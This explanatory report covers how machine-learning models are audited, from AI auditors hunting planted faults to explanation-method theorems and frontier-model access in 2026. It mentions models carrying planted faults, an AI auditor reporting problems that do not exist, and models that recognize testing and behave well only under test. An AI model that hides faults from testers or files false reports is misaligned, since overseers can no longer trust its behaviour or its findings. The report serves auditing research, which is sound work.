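Rachum and colleagues warn that an explanation that helps an AI system repair a model may help a person less. The earlier comparison of simulated and human users supports this warning, because trained agents detected a planted data error more reliably than people did.

AI auditors can read far more than people can. In the study of natural faults, the sparse autoencoder could return 15 concepts for each of 32 words or word fragments, which comes to 480 descriptions per use and 2,400 over five uses. A person would need hours to read them all. If a strong AI system learns nothing from that much material, a person with only an afternoon probably won't either. But a person who knows the field might recognize an important concept that an AI auditor overlooks, and people may be better at noticing that a heat map looks wrong.

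Some weaknesses of AI auditors may also be temporary. The auditor in AuditBench often failed to use its tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable systems may fail less often. A ranking of tools based on one AI auditor could therefore change with the next auditor, even if the tools are just as useful to people as before. A researcher can check for this by having people repeat a small part of the experiment with some tools that did well with the AI auditor and some that did badly.

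Results with AI auditors matter in their own right if AI systems do the auditing. In Liu and Yang's experiment, GPT-6 Astra audited 8 sound models and 24 copies with planted faults, three times each, and could only query them. It found 23 of the 24 faults in all three attempts and the remaining one in none, so an explanation tool could have raised its success rate by at most about 4 percentage points. However, the instructions named the three kinds of fault to look for, and a short program written to search for those kinds found all 24.

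The auditor had much more room to improve on false alarms. It reported an average of 10 problems in each faulty model and 17 in each sound one. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of these were real but small irregularities, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. In faulty models, the auditor nearly always listed the planted fault first, but the first item still wasn't trustworthy, because most of its lists for sound models began with a problem that failed the test or didn't exist.

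In such an audit, a person decides which reports deserve action, and a researcher can test whether explanations help with that decision. Two groups of developers would receive the same list of reports, and one group would also see explanations of the model. The researcher would count how many real faults each group chose to fix and measure how much time it spent on false reports. Both groups should be able to query the model, since Liu and Yang recommend checking an AI auditor's reports that way.

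## Why deep learning models are hard to audit

An auditor can fairly easily test the pneumonia network for a suspected fault, such as reliance on a metal token. Finding a fault nobody suspects, or checking whether an explanation is accurate, is much harder. Some of the obstacles are mathematical and would remain even if every developer were honest. Others depend on what the developer lets the auditor see.

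### Rare faults

Suppose a model fails on 1 input in 10,000. An auditor who tests n random inputs has a (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ chance of missing the fault, so they need about 30,000 inputs to bring that chance below 5%. For rare faults, the number needed to reach this threshold is roughly 3 divided by the fault's frequency. An auditor who tests 1,000 inputs has less than a 10% chance of seeing the fault, yet a service that handles a million inputs a day will produce it about 100 times daily.

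The auditor also has to notice the fault when it appears. About half of the pneumonia network's flags are false alarms, so a false alarm caused by the fault would not stand out. An auditor who tests X-rays from one hospital, however many, will not find a fault that only another hospital's equipment triggers.

Language models are even harder to audit because they can answer the same question differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them.

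To measure such risks with fewer tries, the team alters the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the change by weighting each answer:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The original model gives answer xᵢ with probability p, and the altered model gives it with probability q. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated risk is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would probably have included no harmful ones. In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute-force sampling to reach similar estimates.

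One method alters the model, which requires access to its internals. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and generates more continuations of the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the rare fault. Both methods need a way to recognize the fault automatically, so they can measure known kinds of fault but can't discover new ones.

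Another option is to extrapolate from a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer, then used the ten riskiest to forecast the highest risk in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that people will ask the same kinds of question as in the test, so it can't anticipate a new use of the model.

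### Explanations with almost nothing to check them against

A local explanation, such as one from LIME, describes how a model treats inputs similar to a given one. An auditor could use such descriptions to learn about many inputs at once, but would first have to check whether they are reliable.

Suppose a bank's model uses 20 features, and the explanation of one refusal applies to every applicant whose values fall within a window covering half of each feature's range. If the features are independent and evenly spread, a random applicant falls inside that window with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, so a million past decisions would contain about one other applicant on whom to check the explanation. Real features are correlated, which makes similar applicants more common, but an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features.

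*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves a theorem about the difficulty of auditing explanations. In the paper, an explanation consists of a region around an input and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions in that region. The explanation is bad if the rule and the model disagree on at least a share γ of the cases in the region. The auditor wants to know what share of all explanations are bad, but receives only n random cases, with the model's decision and the explanation for each.

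Let λ be the probability that a random case falls in the smallest region. The theorem says that for every auditing procedure, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the procedure gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time, as long as

n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. Since ε is small, the exponent is close to 1. The number of cases needed therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, so halving the size of the regions nearly doubles it.

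The theorem assumes a model with two possible outputs, tolerances below 1/48, γ below 1/3, and a λ smaller than the square of one of the tolerances. It also assumes that the data are not concentrated on single points, meaning that for any given point, at least one feature almost never takes exactly the same value in another case. The proof constructs models that match their explanations to different degrees but look the same to anyone who sees only a few cases per region. A second theorem shows that a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ is also enough.

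The theorem doesn't cover SHAP, which has no clear region. It is also a worst-case result, so some explanations may be easier to audit. But another result in the paper shows that tiny regions can be unavoidable. In the paper's example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear rule that applies within some distance of the point either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is less than one case in a billion.

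The auditor in the theorem has to take whatever cases turn up. An auditor who could choose the inputs could place them all inside one explanation's region, and a hundred would then give a fair estimate of how often that explanation is wrong. The auditor would need to know where the region ends, which a heat map doesn't show, and be able to create realistic inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that customers can never carry out the audit by pooling their decisions and explanations, and that a third party with more access to the model is needed.

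The provider can also make an explanation more informative by guaranteeing how the model behaves. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) judges an explanation by how far it narrows down what the model could be. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that the model would have accepted them with €5,000 more income. If the model could be any smooth function, this reveals almost nothing about what would happen with €4,000 or €6,000 more. The paper proves that counterfactuals and gradients are uninformative in this sense for smooth functions in general, and that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of any depth. Counterfactuals become informative if the provider guarantees that the output can't change abruptly, and gradients do if the provider guarantees that the explanation holds throughout a stated neighborhood. An auditor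 can ask for such guarantees and test them.

### Explanations that contradict each other

Nobody knows the true explanation of a deep network's output, so auditors often compare several explanation methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction.

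The team then measured how much six explanation methods disagreed. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists. On photos, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well when both scored the same large patches (a correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels showed almost no agreement (a correlation of 0.001).

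In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know how to decide.

Some of these contradictions are only apparent, because both explanations are correct but measure different things. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, while SHAP compares the input with other inputs. If an applicant earns far more than a bank requires, a little more income makes no difference, so the gradient is zero. SHAP can still give income a high score, because most applicants earn less.

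*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends several checks before concluding that two explanation methods disagree. The auditor checks that both methods explain the same output, use the same features, compare the input with the same baseline and treat missing features alike, and that more computation would not change either result. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes many disagreements to features that interact or are correlated, and proposes explaining different regions of the data separately.

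*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that explanation methods can agree and all be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This proposal calls for caution, because an auditor of such a model would lose disagreement as a warning sign without necessarily getting better explanations.

An auditor without access to a model cannot safely study a substitute. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions could have very different attributions, especially when they were of different types, such as a linear model and one made of decision trees. A copy that makes all the same decisions as a bank's model may therefore reach them in a different way.

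### Questions that some attributions cannot answer

Even a correctly calculated attribution can be useless for answering some questions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output, and whether the output depends at all on a given feature, such as a watermark in an X-ray. Auditors and customers often ask both questions.

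The theorem covers methods with two properties. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output on a baseline, such as the training data. Second, if the model just adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score must depend only on that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

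A simple example shows the problem. Three models score loan applicants by income alone, the applicant earns €50,000, and the baseline is an income of €20,000. (The numbers are invented.)

| Model | Score at €20,000 | Score at €40,000 | Score at €50,000 | Score at €60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Income gets an attribution of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in all three models. But earning more would help the applicant under model A, hurt them under model B and make no difference under model C. The attribution depends on how the applicant compares with the baseline, whereas the applicant wants to know how a change in income near €50,000 would affect the result.

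Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any input and any score, provided that the model is flexible enough to behave differently near the input and far from it, and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighborhood in question. Ordinary neural networks meet the first condition. The result is that for any test that uses only the attribution,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is how often the test detects a behavior that the model has, and specificity is how often it correctly reports that the behavior is absent. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, for a total of 1, so no such test is guaranteed to beat guessing.

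In practice, training might produce only models for which attributions work, so the team tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The results for tabular data are more relevant because the image tests were about single pixels, which few auditors would care about. They also fit the earlier results for simulated users, in which LIME helped users predict the effect of changing a feature and SHAP did not.

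The remedy is to query the model directly. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature. By the paper's formula, each random query then has at least a 40% chance of revealing such an effect. Five queries give a sensitivity of at least 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, with no false alarms. For ten features that may matter only in combination, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the auditor would need roughly 20,000 queries, according to the paper. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works best when the auditor suspects only a few features.

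Scoring features in groups may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple models if the features are correlated, and that scores for groups of features can succeed in those cases.

### Relying on the provider

A customer usually gets both the decision and its explanation from the same company, which may have reasons to hide how it decides. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin color but blames their shoes. They prove that someone who sees only one decision and its explanation cannot detect such a lie, because some rule that ignores the forbidden feature would always lead to the same decision in that case. An explanation based on that rule would fit everything the customer can see.

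An auditor can expose a false explanation by finding two applicants who match on every permitted feature but receive different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan tested how often such pairs turn up, using a small neural network trained on German credit data. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases when they replaced four sensitive features at once with those of another applicant, and in 0.27% when they replaced only the feature for sex and marital status.

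If a share r of pairs reveals the problem, an auditor needs to test ln(0.01)/ln(1 − r) pairs for a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. That is about 110 pairs for all four features and 1,700 for sex and marital status. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, but those figures are for a 99.9% chance.) A regulator could test that many pairs, but one customer could not, and a company can limit how many queries it answers.

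Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the company. With *ExpProof*, a system by Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), the company publishes a code that commits it to one model without revealing the model's parameters. Each explanation then comes with a mathematical proof that the company calculated it from that model using an agreed version of LIME. In tests on small neural networks, creating a proof took up to 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. Large networks would presumably take much longer. The proof can't show that LIME's explanation is informative or that the model is fair.

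### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. The table applies the main ones to the pneumonia network.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and see the outputs | Erase the metal token and run the network again |
| White-box | Also read the parameters and internal activity, calculate gradients and retrain the model | Use gradients to search for small image changes that reverse a diagnosis |
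| Documentation (the paper's "outside-the-box" access) | Study the training data, code and the developer's own tests | Notice that pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's training images than in the other's |

Grey-box access lies between the first two and gives the auditor some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones they think of. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place. Auditors with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently, and can retrain a model to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. Documentation lets them trace a fault to its source and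 choose better tests.

The main objection to giving auditors full access to a model is that its parameters could leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers without being able to copy the model, or having them work in a secure room.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access should be the minimum auditors get. It lets them observe the behavior of the system itself, whereas a suspicious line of code or an odd dataset may have no effect on that behavior. The same audit still works after the developer changes the model's design. It also costs less than inspecting the internals and doesn't require the developer to reveal trade secrets.

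Such audits can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. One proposal for deciding how much more access to grant is to treat an audit as a statistical test. The regulator first decides what to presume, for example that the model treats two groups equally, and how often the audit may wrongly reject or accept this. The auditor then gets the access needed to meet those error rates.

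The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A regulator who wants to know whether the pneumonia network misses more cases at one hospital than at another needs only black-box access and enough X-rays with known diagnoses. The regulator can find out why more easily with the training data. White-box access matters most when an auditor can't create the relevant situation by choosing inputs, but it doesn't guarantee a better audit, because tools for examining a model's internals had mixed results in the tests described earlier.

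### What outside auditors get in 2026

Auditors of the most advanced AI models now see more than they used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude did not count as an audit because it lacked the access for a proper evaluation and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited step-by-step reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also shared nonpublic information, such as how they used the models internally.

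This was a pilot project, and such access is not yet normal. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) had concluded that even the best outside assessments lacked features standard in other industries, such as extensive use of nonpublic information. In May, Apollo Research (2026), which also evaluates AI models, called for white-box access because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only when tested could pass any number of black-box tests.

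Auditors also have little time before a model is released. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the newsletter writer miclchen, lists how long outside testers had. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 in 2025, while the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Eight days may be enough to run a prepared set of tests, but leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

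News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers frequently give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Outsiders often don't get these versions, which make dangerous abilities easier to find because they refuse fewer requests. All the major US developers take part in the testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but they do so voluntarily.

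Six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They made this commitment in an accord signed at the White House in September. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding and sets no detailed technical standards for what auditors must test.

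These arrangements cover only the largest AI companies. A hospital that buys a pneumonia network gets whatever access it negotiates, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It could ask for unlimited queries, a table of the training images by hospital and diagnosis, and notice of every update, since each update may introduce new faults.
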